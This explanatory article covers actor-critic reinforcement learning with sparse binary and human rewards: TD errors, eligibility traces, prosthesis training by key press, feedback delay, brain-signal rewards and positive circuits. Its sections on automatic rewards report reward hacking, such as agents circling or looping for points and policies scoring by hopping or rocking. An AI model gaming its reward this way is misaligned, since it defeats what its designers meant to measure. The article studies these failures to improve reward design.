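# Human judgements as the reward in actor-critic reinforcement learning with sparse binary rewards

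## Actor-critic learning and the faults of automatic rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent is not shown the correct behaviour, but receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In most applications, another program computes an automatic reward from sensors, a simulator or a metric. Where that program measures the task badly, a person can watch the agent and supply a human reward instead, often just a yes or a no. The same learning algorithm can use both kinds of reward. Actor-critic methods, a widely used family of algorithms, split the learner into an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward.

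### States, actions and return

At every time step the agent observes a state, for a robot arm perhaps the angles of its joints and the position of a cup, and takes an action, such as a small movement of one motor. The action leads to a reward and a new state. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$. One attempt at the task, from start to end, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment $t$, with later rewards counting for less:

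$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The aim of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. Suppose that in a ten-step episode the last action earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The tenth state, from which the agent takes the last action, is worth 1. The ninth is worth 0.9, the eighth 0.81, and the first $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. In a hundred-step episode, the first state would be worth only about 0.00003, so designers of long tasks choose a discount factor closer to 1. With a factor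 of 0.99, the first of a hundred states is still worth about 0.37.

### The actor-critic loop

The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. The actor holds the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The critic holds a function $\hat v(s,w)$, with parameters $w$, that predicts the return from a state. In current systems both are usually neural networks. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, give the simplest version as a loop:

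1. The actor draws an action $A$ from its policy in the present state $S$.
2. The agent carries out the action and receives a reward $R$ and a next state $S'$.
3. The critic computes the temporal-difference error, or TD error: $\delta = R + \gamma \hat v(S',w) - \hat v(S,w)$. If the episode has ended, the prediction for $S'$ counts as 0.
4. The critic corrects its prediction: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\, \delta\, \nabla \hat v(S,w)$.
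5. The actor corrects its policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\, \delta\, \nabla \ln \pi(A|S,\theta)$.
6. $S'$ becomes the present state and the loop starts again.

The TD error compares a prediction made before the action with a better-informed one made after it, when one reward has already arrived. A positive error means that the step went better than the critic predicted. The term $\nabla \ln \pi(A|S,\theta)$ is the direction in which the parameters have to move for the action just taken to become more likely, so a positive error makes that action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The step sizes $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_\theta$ set how far each correction goes. (With discounting, Sutton and Barto also multiply the actor's correction by $\gamma^t$, a factor that many implementations leave out.)

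If the critic's predictions were exact, the TD error would on average equal the advantage of the action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. An actor can also learn without a critic, as in the REINFORCE algorithm, which waits for the end of the episode and weights every action by the return that followed it. Its corrections point in the right direction on average, but they vary so much between episodes that learning is slow. A critic removes much of this noise but adds bias, because wrong predictions produce wrong corrections to the actor. The critic's job is to predict accurately, and *Metatrace Actor-Critic* (2018) warns against adjusting it in a way that merely makes the actor's performance look better.

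Nothing in the loop depends on where $R$ comes from. A simulator can compute it, or a person can press a key.

### How a late reward reaches early actions

Suppose that the critic in the ten-step example stores one prediction per state, starts with 0 everywhere, and moves each prediction all the way to the new estimate (a step size of 1). In the first successful episode, the TD error is 0 for nine steps because the reward and both predictions are 0. On the last step it is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so only the prediction for the tenth state changes and only the last action becomes more likely. In the second successful episode, the TD error on the ninth step is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, and the prediction for the ninth state rises to 0.9. Credit for the reward moves back one state per successful episode and reaches the first action only in the tenth. Practical step sizes are much smaller. With a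 step size of 0.1, the prediction for the first state after ten successes is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, while the true value is 0.39.

An eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states and actions, speeds this up. In the notation of Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, the trace $z$ and the correction are

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \delta_t z_t,$$

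where $g_t$ is the gradient for the present state and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back credit reaches. At each step the old trace fades by the factor $\gamma\lambda$ and the new gradient comes on top. A state that the agent left $k$ steps ago keeps the weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, and a single TD error corrects all recent states in proportion to their weights. The actor keeps a trace of its own, built from the gradients of $\ln \pi$, so early actions gain credit at the same moment. The table gives the critic's predictions after one successful episode of the example, again with a step size of 1.

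| State | True value | One-step update ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9th | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 8th | 0.81 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 5th | 0.59 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 1st | 0.39 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The last column looks perfect only because the example has no randomness. With $\lambda = 1$, every action in an episode receives credit for the outcome, even useless ones, and the corrections become about as noisy as those of REINFORCE. A wrong verdict at the end of an episode also spreads back to earlier actions. Designers therefore tend to choose intermediate values; *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 0.8 for actor-critic learners on seven simulated robot tasks.

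Sutton and Barto treat eligibility traces and the critic as two separate ways to handle delayed reward. Traces help from the first success onwards. The critic needs more experience, but once its predictions are good, a helpful action produces a positive TD error on the same step, even if the reward arrives much later.

With deep networks, the actor-critic loop is fragile when the learner uses each step once and then discards it. Elsayed and colleagues ran the classical actor-critic on 50 simulated control tasks, picked the best of 30 settings for each task, and still found a median score close to that of a random policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two of the most common modern methods, store experience and learn from it in batches. When the researchers cut that store to a single step, both methods failed too. Step-by-step learning worked after they rescaled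 inputs and rewards, normalised the signals inside the network and capped the size of each correction. This matters in practice for human rewards because a person who reacts to the agent live produces a stream of single steps.

### Why rare success is hard to learn from

A sparse binary reward has two values and is informative only rarely, often only at the end of an episode. It is easy to write down, and Yu and colleagues define it as 1 if the state accomplishes the goal and 0 if it does not, but they judge it very inefficient for learning.

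Until an episode succeeds, every reward is 0. A critic that starts at 0 therefore computes a TD error of $0 + \gamma \times 0 - 0 = 0$ at every step, and neither critic nor actor changes. A critic that starts from other values does produce errors, but these only pull its predictions towards 0 and carry no information about the task. Traces don't help, because there is no reward for them to spread. The agent has to find its first success by chance, which can be very unlikely. If each of ten steps offers four actions and only one sequence succeeds, a random policy finds it about once in a million episodes. Sutton and Barto point out that the policy is part of the problem, because it keeps the agent away from the states where it could receive reward.

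An experiment with video generators shows how much a model's initial success rate matters. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Maze, the video has to trace a path to the goal without crossing walls. In FlowFree, it has to join coloured endpoints by paths that do not overlap. After learning from videos of correct solutions, the model solved 66.1 per cent of the test mazes and 2.4 per cent of the FlowFree puzzles. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct video and 0 for any other. After 1,000 training steps, the success rate on mazes had risen to 72.9 per cent. On FlowFree, it had stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 per cent, ending at 2.5.

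This experiment used SDE-GRPO, a form of group relative policy optimisation, which has no critic. The model generates a group of videos for the same puzzle, 16 in the standard set-up, and the algorithm rates each video by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. At a success rate of 2.4 per cent on every puzzle, 68 per cent of groups would contain no success, and the share rises if the successes cluster on a few easy puzzles. At 66.1 per cent, nearly every group would contain both successes and failures. The model therefore had some signal to learn from on FlowFree, but not much, and 1,000 training steps did not change the result. The experiment did not test a critic, but an actor-critic learner would face the same shortage, since its critic would also have little except zeros to learn from.

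Zhu and colleagues also tried a denser reward, which gave partial credit for things such as keeping the endpoints in place and filling the grid. It raised the success rate on FlowFree, which had been low, to 7.9 per cent. On 1,000 test mazes, where the binary reward had already achieved 72.9 per cent, the denser reward achieved 72.2 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Replacing the reward program with a person does not in itself make rewards less sparse. A person who answers yes or no once per episode provides as little information as an automatic completion check, and an agent that never succeeds receives only "no". Human feedback can only improve learning through better judgements, or through judgements of single steps and partial progress.

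### Four faults of automatic rewards

Partial credit also has a drawback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which a language model writes and revises the reward program, describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to learn from, which may depart from what the designer wants, and faithful ones, such as a flag for task completion, which may be too sparse. The details of the program can greatly affect whether the policy succeeds. In one run, a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated button-pressing task, and all eight passed an initial check. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, while the worst produced one that never succeeded.

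One fault is that the program can miss a success. Suppose a camera has to confirm that a cup is on a shelf, but the robot's arm blocks the view. The reward is 0 even though the cup is in place. If the critic had predicted success, it now computes a negative TD error, and the actor makes the right action less likely. When successes are rare, the program may have missed the only one in thousands of episodes.

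Automatic rewards can also make the opposite error and score a failure as a success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, each with its own reward program. Two of its authors rated videos of trained policies on the walking and crawling tasks. Nine of 67 policies scored above 75 per cent on the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and an unnatural gait may still count as walking or crawling. The study's scripted tests are stronger evidence, because hand-written policies earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking in place.

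A program may also measure a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute than the goal and usually correlates with it. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute reported rewarding a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop through three targets because this scored more than finishing the race. Sutton and Barto warn that adding rewards for subgoals carries this risk. They prefer to give the critic a good initial guess of the values, or to start with an easier task and make it harder as the agent improves.

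Finally, a robot may have no sensor for something the reward should depend on. In Assistax, a simulator of care tasks, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's main reward even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The simulator could compute the force, and a separate reward for the patient's preferences gave the policy a poor score. On a real robot without a force sensor, a reward program could not penalize the force because it would have no measurement of it.

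Human judgement cannot always make up for the faults of an automatic reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared raters' verdicts on task completion with benchmark scores and found a correlation of 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks such as pushing objects and opening drawers, but only 0.36 on Assistax. The authors attribute the lower figure to the difficulty of seeing contact force on video. The benchmark scores may also be wrong on such tasks, so the low correlation does not show whether the scores or the raters' verdicts were at fault. It does suggest that a patient who feels the pressure would be a better judge than someone watching.

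The four faults overlap, and a single reward program can have all of them. Missed successes and passed failures are wrong verdicts, while proxies and missing sensors cause wrong verdicts. Learning makes the problem worse, because the agent tries far more behaviours than the designer checked and keeps those that are rewarded. The result is usually called reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to measure. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of it when they removed a penalty that kept the video model close to its earlier behaviour. The model could then produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the checking program. In theory, the problem is close to unavoidable. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, across all stochastic policies, if a proxy ranks policies differently from the true reward, some change of policy will raise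 the proxy reward and lower the true reward, unless one of the two is constant.

In practice, designers train an agent, watch it, judge it by the criteria that the reward program was supposed to capture, and then change the program. Sutton and Barto describe this routine as an informal search by trial and error. Human judgement enters the routine between training runs, but it can also enter the training itself. The simplest remedy is to use human reward alone, so that a person's judgement replaces $R$ in the loop. Alternatively, people label a limited number of attempts, and a reward model, a network trained to predict their labels, supplies the reward from then on. The third option is to combine human and automatic reward, so that the program provides frequent rewards and the person corrects what it measures badly.

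## Using a person's approval directly as the reward

A 2011 prosthesis experiment used human reward alone, given as key presses for approval and disapproval. Its methods are old but simple enough to follow number by number, and the same difficulties persist in later work, above all slow human reactions.

### Training an arm by key press

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained the controller of a myoelectric prosthesis, a powered artificial limb controlled by electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. They used human reward because an amputee may want help zipping up a backpack and be unable to express that in joint angles or motor commands, but can easily see whether the arm is doing it. The experiment used the person's approval as the reward $R$, though whether approval should count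 as reward at all is open to dispute.

Electrodes recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied person's biceps, triceps and the muscles that bend and extend the wrist. The person reached, relaxed or retracted the arm at ten-second intervals. The researchers made one recording of about five minutes for training and another on a different day for testing. They replayed the training recording to the learner, which had to move the elbow and wrist of a simulated robot arm into the posture that matched each activity.

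The state consisted of four numbers: two joint angles and two muscle signals, each the difference between the signals of two opposing muscles. Tile coding, which lays grids over the space of possible states and records which cells contain the current state, turned these numbers into a long list of zeros and ones. With 25 shifted copies of each of four grids, and one feature that is always on, the list had 4,636,426 entries, of which exactly 101 were 1 at any moment. The critic was linear, so its prediction was the sum of 101 weights, which takes little enough computation for a laptop. The learner chose an action and updated its weights after every 5 ms of recorded data.

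The actor was Gaussian. For each joint it drew a velocity command $a$ from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ both depended on the state:

$$\mu = w_\mu^\top x(s), \qquad \sigma = \exp\left(w_\sigma^\top x(s) + \log \sigma_c\right), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

Here $x(s)$ is the list of features and $\sigma_c$ the initial spread. The researchers set $\sigma_c$ to 1023, the largest command that the arm accepted, so at first it moved almost at random. After each action the critic computed the TD error $\delta$ with a discount factor of 0.99, and the actor corrected its mean and its spread through separate eligibility traces:

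$$e_\mu \leftarrow \lambda e_\mu + (a-\mu)\,x(s), \qquad w_\mu \leftarrow w_\mu + \alpha_w\, \delta\, e_\mu,$$

$$e_\sigma \leftarrow \lambda e_\sigma + \left[\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right] x(s), \qquad w_\sigma \leftarrow w_\sigma + \alpha_w\, \delta\, e_\sigma.$$

The upper line moves the mean towards actions that went better than predicted and away from those that went worse. The lower line changes how much the actor explores by shrinking the spread when an action close to the mean turns out well and widening it when an action far from the mean does. The traces decayed with $\lambda = 0.3$ at each update.

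To make the task easier, the researchers first trained each joint alone for 100,000 steps while the other joint performed the desired motion automatically. The learner then controlled both joints.

### Two rewards for the same task

Pilarski and colleagues trained one policy with an automatic reward and another with a reward from a human trainer, who saw a three-dimensional model of the target posture laid over the arm's actual posture.

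| | Automatic reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1.0 when both joints were within 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) of target | +0.5 for an approving key press |
| Negative | −0.5 at every other step | −0.5 for a disapproving key press |
| No verdict | never | 0 |
| Length of training | 750,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
| Trainer's time | none | under 10 minutes |

Both policies kept the joints on target for most of the test recording. Under human reward, the spread of the commands fell from 1023 to below 1 in the relaxed posture, but only to below 400 in the retracted one, where the arm still jittered. More training reduced the spread further. In some postures the human-trained arm also settled consistently a little above or below the target, which the researchers attributed largely to the trainer's choices. If the trainer approves of a posture because it looks right, the arm learns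 that posture. This may suit a wearer with their own preferences, though it is an error under the automatic reward.

The two conditions in the table differ in the size of the rewards and the length of training, so comparing them doesn't show that ten minutes of approval can replace an hour of automatic reward. Nobody knows whether the automatic condition needed all of its 750,000 steps. The results are plots of joint angles, without a success rate or an average error to compare. The muscle signals came from one person, and the arm was simulated. The ten-minute figure also doesn't match the 300,000 training steps, which at 5 ms each make 25 minutes of muscle data. Either the simulation ran faster than real time or the trainer took part in only some of the training.

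The experiment does establish that approval alone can take an actor-critic learner from random movement to a usable policy. More recently, Freitag, Karayiannidis and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment*, started with a controller already trained on labelled muscle recordings and used reinforcement learning only to refine it while people played a game. Decoding accuracy during play doubled, and performance in a separate motion test improved by 39 per cent.

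### A key press comes late

People need time to see what the arm does, form an opinion and press a key. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports a typical delay of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is 40 to 160 updates for a learner that updates every 5 ms. An eligibility trace with a decay of 0.3 keeps 30 per cent of an action's weight after one update and only 0.8 per cent after four. By the time the trainer presses the key, the trace of the action they meant to reward has disappeared, so the approval strengthens whatever the arm did in the last few hundredths of a second.

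The critic can bridge part of the gap. With a discount factor of 0.99, its predictions could carry credit back over 100 updates after enough repetitions, but in the human condition the learner went through its five-minute recording only about five times. The critic also assigns credit to whatever regularly comes before a key press, whether or not the trainer was reacting to it.

Pilarski and colleagues added a remedy of their own. Each human reward left a decaying remainder on the following steps,

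$$r_{t+1} = 0.01\, r_t + r_h,$$

where $r_h$ is the new key press, if there is one. The researchers report that without the remainder the TD error stayed high and the policy did not settle, and that they found a suitable decay by experiment. The printed value is puzzling. A reward of 0.5 leaves 0.005 on the next step and 0.00005 on the one after, so the remainder is practically gone within 10 ms and adds about 1 per cent to the total. That can hardly bridge a gap of half a second. A decay of 0.99 would leave 37 per cent after half a second, and a misprint or a different convention is possible. However, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, also give 0.01 for the corresponding setting.

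The remainder, whatever its size, is applied to steps after the key press, although the behaviour that earned the approval came before it. This helps only if the arm is still doing the same thing, as it usually was in the prosthesis task. Each posture lasted about ten seconds, or 2,000 updates, so even after a delay of 160 updates the arm was in nearly the same state and the correct command was still to stay put. Late approval therefore still rewarded the right action, except just after a change of posture, when a judgement of the old posture can be applied to the new one.

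A fast movement has no such margin. If the arm swings past a cup in 0.2 seconds and the trainer approves 0.5 seconds later, the credit goes to whatever the arm is doing by then, not to the swing.

Other methods assign the reward to earlier steps. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the most common solution is to fix the number of past steps a verdict applies to. COACH, the method of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, assigns each verdict to the events of $d$ steps earlier and uses eligibility traces to spread it over older ones. TAMER, a framework for learning from live human evaluations, treats the delay as random. As *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes it, each earlier step receives a share of the reward equal to the probability that the person was reacting to that step.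 If every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely and each step lasts 5 ms, 120 steps receive 1/120 of the reward each. A posture held through the whole window receives all of the reward, while a movement of 0.2 seconds receives at most a third. An agent can instead pause after every step until the person has answered, but a prosthesis in daily use could not.

Ignoring the delay in a person's feedback can be worse than having no trainer. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which worked with yes-or-no feedback and random delays, found that human feedback could harm existing learning algorithms when they treated it as immediate. It is less clear how exact the correction for delay must be. The method in *DQN-TAMER* still succeeded when the real distribution of delays differed from the assumed one, but *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) warns that such a mismatch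 can greatly affect performance. Both may be right, but for mismatches of different sizes.

### When approval is inconsistent

Approval is hard for the critic to learn from even when the trainer gives it at perfectly regular intervals. Suppose a trainer rewards a held posture with 0.5 once a second, or once every 200 updates, and the critic cannot distinguish these 200 steps. The average reward is 0.0025 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the critic's value estimate settles at $0.0025/(1-0.99) = 0.25$. Each step without a key press then produces a TD error of $0 + 0.99 \times 0.25 - 0.25 = -0.0025$, and each key press produces one of 0.4975. These errors cancel over each second but continue indefinitely, and the large one coincides with whichever random variation the actor tried at that moment. An automatic reward of 1 at every step would lead to a value of 100 and a TD error of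 $1 + 99 - 100 = 0$.

An inconsistent trainer also causes prediction errors. If the trainer loses interest and stops pressing, every step produces a small negative error until the critic's prediction falls to 0. If the trainer starts to disapprove of a posture they used to approve of, each press produces an error of about −0.5.

These errors also affect the actor's spread. The bracket in the update for $\sigma$ is negative for actions within one standard deviation of the mean, which are about 68 per cent of all actions, so a negative TD error on such an action widens the spread. A negative error on an action further out narrows it. These actions are less frequent, but their effect is larger on average. If the errors were unrelated to the action, the two effects would cancel on average and the spread would drift in no consistent direction. The spread grows steadily where actions near the mean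 now do worse than those further away.

Pilarski and colleagues regard this as a strength. When the wearer's wishes or muscles change, rewards no longer match predictions and the actor explores again, so nobody has to recalibrate the arm. But the algorithm treats a lapse of attention in the same way as a change of mind, and the researchers warn that prolonged inconsistency may spoil a good policy. They infer this from the update rule and did not test how much inconsistency it would take. The worry is still realistic, since *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that people tend to give less positive feedback over time. Freezing the policy after training would prevent the damage, but the arm could then no longer adapt.

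### Controlling and judging at once

The wearer of a prosthesis would have to operate the arm and judge it at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski tested this with 13 people and a simulated humanoid robot. A program bent and straightened the robot's right elbow, and an actor-critic learner had to make the left elbow mirror it. Participants flexed or relaxed their right wrist in time with the robot, which gave the learner a muscle signal, and pressed keys with their left hand to give rewards of +1 or −0.5. Each person also did one run with only control and one with only feedback. Each run had 10,400 steps of about 30 ms and lasted a little over five minutes.

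Neither the robot's elbow error over the last 5,000 steps nor the quality of the muscle signal differed significantly between the three conditions. According to the study's abstract, people give less feedback when they also have to control the robot. The feedback counts were lower in that case, but the difference was not significant. Some participants said they found it difficult to concentrate on both tasks.

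Participants gave less feedback when the target elbow began to move, and more again once the robot had come to rest. They took about 20 steps, or 660 ms, to adjust their own muscles to a movement, which left them little attention for judging. Movements therefore received the least approval, and they are also affected most when approval is delayed.

This experiment cannot show how well approval works alone, because Mathewson and Pilarski added the key presses to an automatic reward that already measured the distance from the target. The learner also converged without human feedback, although human feedback improved learning in their 2016 work on a harder version of the task.

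### Reading approval from brain signals

If pressing keys takes too much attention, a decoder might instead read the person's judgement from brain activity. Most attempts use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and look for the error-related potential, a response that arises when a person notices a mistake. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, such signals should make delays easier to handle because their timing varies less than that of a deliberate response. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* found 13 relevant studies, all conducted in laboratories. In one line of this work, a robot learned online which action matched each human gesture, using the error-related potential as its reward.

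More recent experiments with robot arms rely on recordings. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used soft actor-critic to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and place it among obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability $p$ that a person perceived an error, and the learner received a weighted reward of $1 - p$, plus a sparse reward for success and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, the success rate was 0.39, compared with 0.00 for the sparse reward alone and 0.54 for a dense automatic reward.

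A few months later, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight on a similar task. They used $0.5 - p$, so an undecided decoder added nothing. The success rate rose from 0.22 without brain signals to 0.37 at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 0.14 at a weight of 0.5. They suspect that a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the policy too cautious, and the arm did collide least at 0.5. In the earlier experiment, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best returns. Neither optimum is well established, because the standard deviations around these success rates were 0.3 to 0.45.

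Both experiments replayed the same public brain recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot years before. Those people never saw the simulated arm, so their brain signals were not reactions to its actions, and the results depend on how the experimenters paired recordings with actions. The results indicate how well a learner copes with this kind of noisy judgement. A test with people who watch the arm as it learns would provide much stronger evidence.

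A slower technique, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), measures blood flow in the front of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or steered agents in three simulated tasks. Their decoders distinguished good from poor behaviour with an average F1 score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.50. On people left out of training, the decoders scored between 0.44 and 0.54, which is about chance. The signal also lags by 5 to 7 seconds, in which time the 2011 prosthesis controller would make 1,000 to 1,400 updates.

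Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) followed up with *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, in which they fed recordings from 21 people to an actor-critic learner with a simulated robot arm. Adding the decoded signal to the reward brought little or no improvement, but adding it to the critic's estimates of how good each action was sped up learning. This gain shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoder's output. However, the decoder had learned from labels that compared each action with near-optimal policies, and the researchers acknowledge that a participant's own judgement may differ from those labels.

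The largest reported gain comes from simulated driving. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded the EEG of 20 drivers when the car in front braked suddenly. They trained a network to predict from the scene, with 82 per cent accuracy, whether the brain would respond strongly, and subtracted its output from an automatic reward for safe driving. In emergency braking, the average driving score was 79 out of 100, compared with 16 without the brain-based term and 66 with a reward model trained on 2,000 human comparisons of video clips. The scores varied widely across the five training runs. The brain response grows with surprise and mental effort, and it was recorded while the participants themselves were driving. The network therefore learned which scenes are demanding for a driver, without anyone having approved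 or disapproved of the agent's driving.

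## What a judgement on a single step measures

The 2011 prosthesis controller treated every key press as reward. But a person who calls an action "good" may mean that the step was good in itself (an immediate reward), that it was a sensible step towards the goal (a long-run value), or that it was better than what the agent usually does (an advantage). The learner receives the same number in all three cases, so the designer has to decide how to interpret it, and each interpretation leads to a different algorithm. The table gives the signal that corrects the actor under each interpretation, where $h$ is the person's judgement.

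| What "good" means | Signal that corrects the actor | Later judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | $h + \gamma \hat v(S') - \hat v(S)$ | count, at a discount |
| Long-run value | $h - \hat v(S)$ | ignored |
| Better than usual | $h$ | ignored |

The first signal is the ordinary TD error. The second is the same error with a discount factor of 0, so the critic predicts only the next judgement. The third can be computed without a critic.

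### Approval as ordinary reward

Suppose an agent has to walk to a door five steps away, where the episode ends, and a trainer gives +1 for every step that looks acceptable. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the door gives a return of $1 + 0.99 + \cdots + 0.99^4 \approx 4.9$. If the agent walks in a circle forever and the trainer approves every step, the return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. An agent that maximises its return will therefore avoid the door.

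The critic makes the mistake worse. Once it has learned the value of circling, it predicts 100 for the state just before the door. If the agent then walks through the door and the trainer approves, the TD error is $1 + 0 - 100 = -99$, and the actor makes the approved step less likely. The trainer would have to give that step a reward of more than 100 to make finishing the better choice. A lower discount factor narrows the gap between circling and finishing. At 0.9, circling is worth 10 and the direct route 4.1, and at 0 the agent compares only the next judgement, which is 1 either way.

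The trainer doesn't have to approve of the whole circle for this to happen. An average reward of 0.5 per step still makes the circle worth 50. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, call a loop with a positive total a positive circuit. They expected real trainers to create many of them, because people tend to give more approval than disapproval. In a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8 per cent of all rewards were positive, and 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. In two earlier experiments with Tetris and a driving task, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, yet their trainers approved more than they disapproved.

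Knox and Stone first tested different discount factors on stored judgements from 19 people who had trained an agent in mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. A model of each person's judgements supplied the reward for 4,000 new episodes. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents collected more predicted approval than agents that maximised only the next predicted judgement. However, the 19 people had trained agents of the second kind, and might have judged differently if their agents had planned ahead.

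A second experiment removed this doubt. People recruited online trained a simulated robot live to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest path took 19 moves. The learner, VI-TAMER, kept a model of the trainer's judgements and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move. This made its behaviour almost optimal for the reward it was given, so a failure could be attributed to how it interpreted the reward. Training ended after five successes or 300 moves. The 42 trainers were divided among five discount factors. Significantly more agents reached the water all five times with a factor of 0 than with 0.9 or 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, though each group had only seven to ten trainers.

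Afterwards, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had given mostly negative reward. Trainers did try to adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. At each discount factor, the most positive trainers were those whose agents never reached the water. This link need not hold in every task, and Mathewson and Pilarski found none in their 2017 arm experiment.

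### Why it matters whether the task ends

Walking through the door reduces the agent's return so much because the approval stops there. If the agent instead returned to the start and carried on, finishing would be worth $4.9 + 0.99^5 \times 100 = 100$, the same as circling, and any extra approval at the door would make finishing the better choice. More generally, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that can end, but not in one that continues forever.

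Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers, and the harm from high discount factors largely disappeared. Nineteen of 23 agents reached the water five times with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The differences among factors below 1 were not significant.

Agents that looked further ahead also adapted better when their route was blocked. When the researchers blocked the path that successful agents had learned, nine of the 19 trained with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower factors. Of the same 19, 18 also reached the water from all ten cells tested off the usual path. These agents had learned something about where the goal was, as well as which moves the trainer liked.

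This success depended on recalculating every cell. In the continuing task, a variant that concentrated its updates on cells near the robot took a median of 250 moves to reach its first success, instead of 70. Its value estimates started at 0 and most reward was positive, so the cells it updated most often ended up with the highest estimates. The robot therefore stayed near places it had already visited. An actor-critic learner can have the same problem because it corrects its predictions only for states it visits.

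A trainer could avoid positive circuits by giving only punishment, so that the learner does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. That fails if an episode can also end badly. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water, and constant punishment would have taught the robot to jump into it. In the version with separate episodes, the learner with local updates outperformed the one that recalculated everything, probably because it was worse at finding the positive circuits.

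The prosthesis experiment avoided most of this trouble. Holding a posture has no final step, and with an update every 5 ms, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward one second away a weight of only 0.13. Knox and Stone therefore class the learner as short-sighted, despite its high discount factor.

### Approval that already looks ahead

A trainer who approves of a step towards the door may already be thinking of the door. If so, adding up later judgements counts the same future twice. TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, avoids this by ignoring them. After allowing for reaction delay, it trains a model $\hat R_H(s,a)$ to predict the judgement for any action in any state. It then picks the action with the highest prediction:

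$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat R_H(s,a').$$

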